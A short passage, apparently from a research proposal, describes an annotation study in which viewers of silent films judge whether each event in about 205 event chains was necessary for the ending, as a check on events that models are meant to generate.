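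Testing whether an event was necessary requires a different question. For each event in a chain, people who have watched the film could judge whether the ending would still have happened without it. The silent films have 205 chains of about eight events each, so each person would make roughly 1,200 judgements, leaving out the start and end events. That is manageable, and it would show which of the events models are supposed to write made a difference to the ending.
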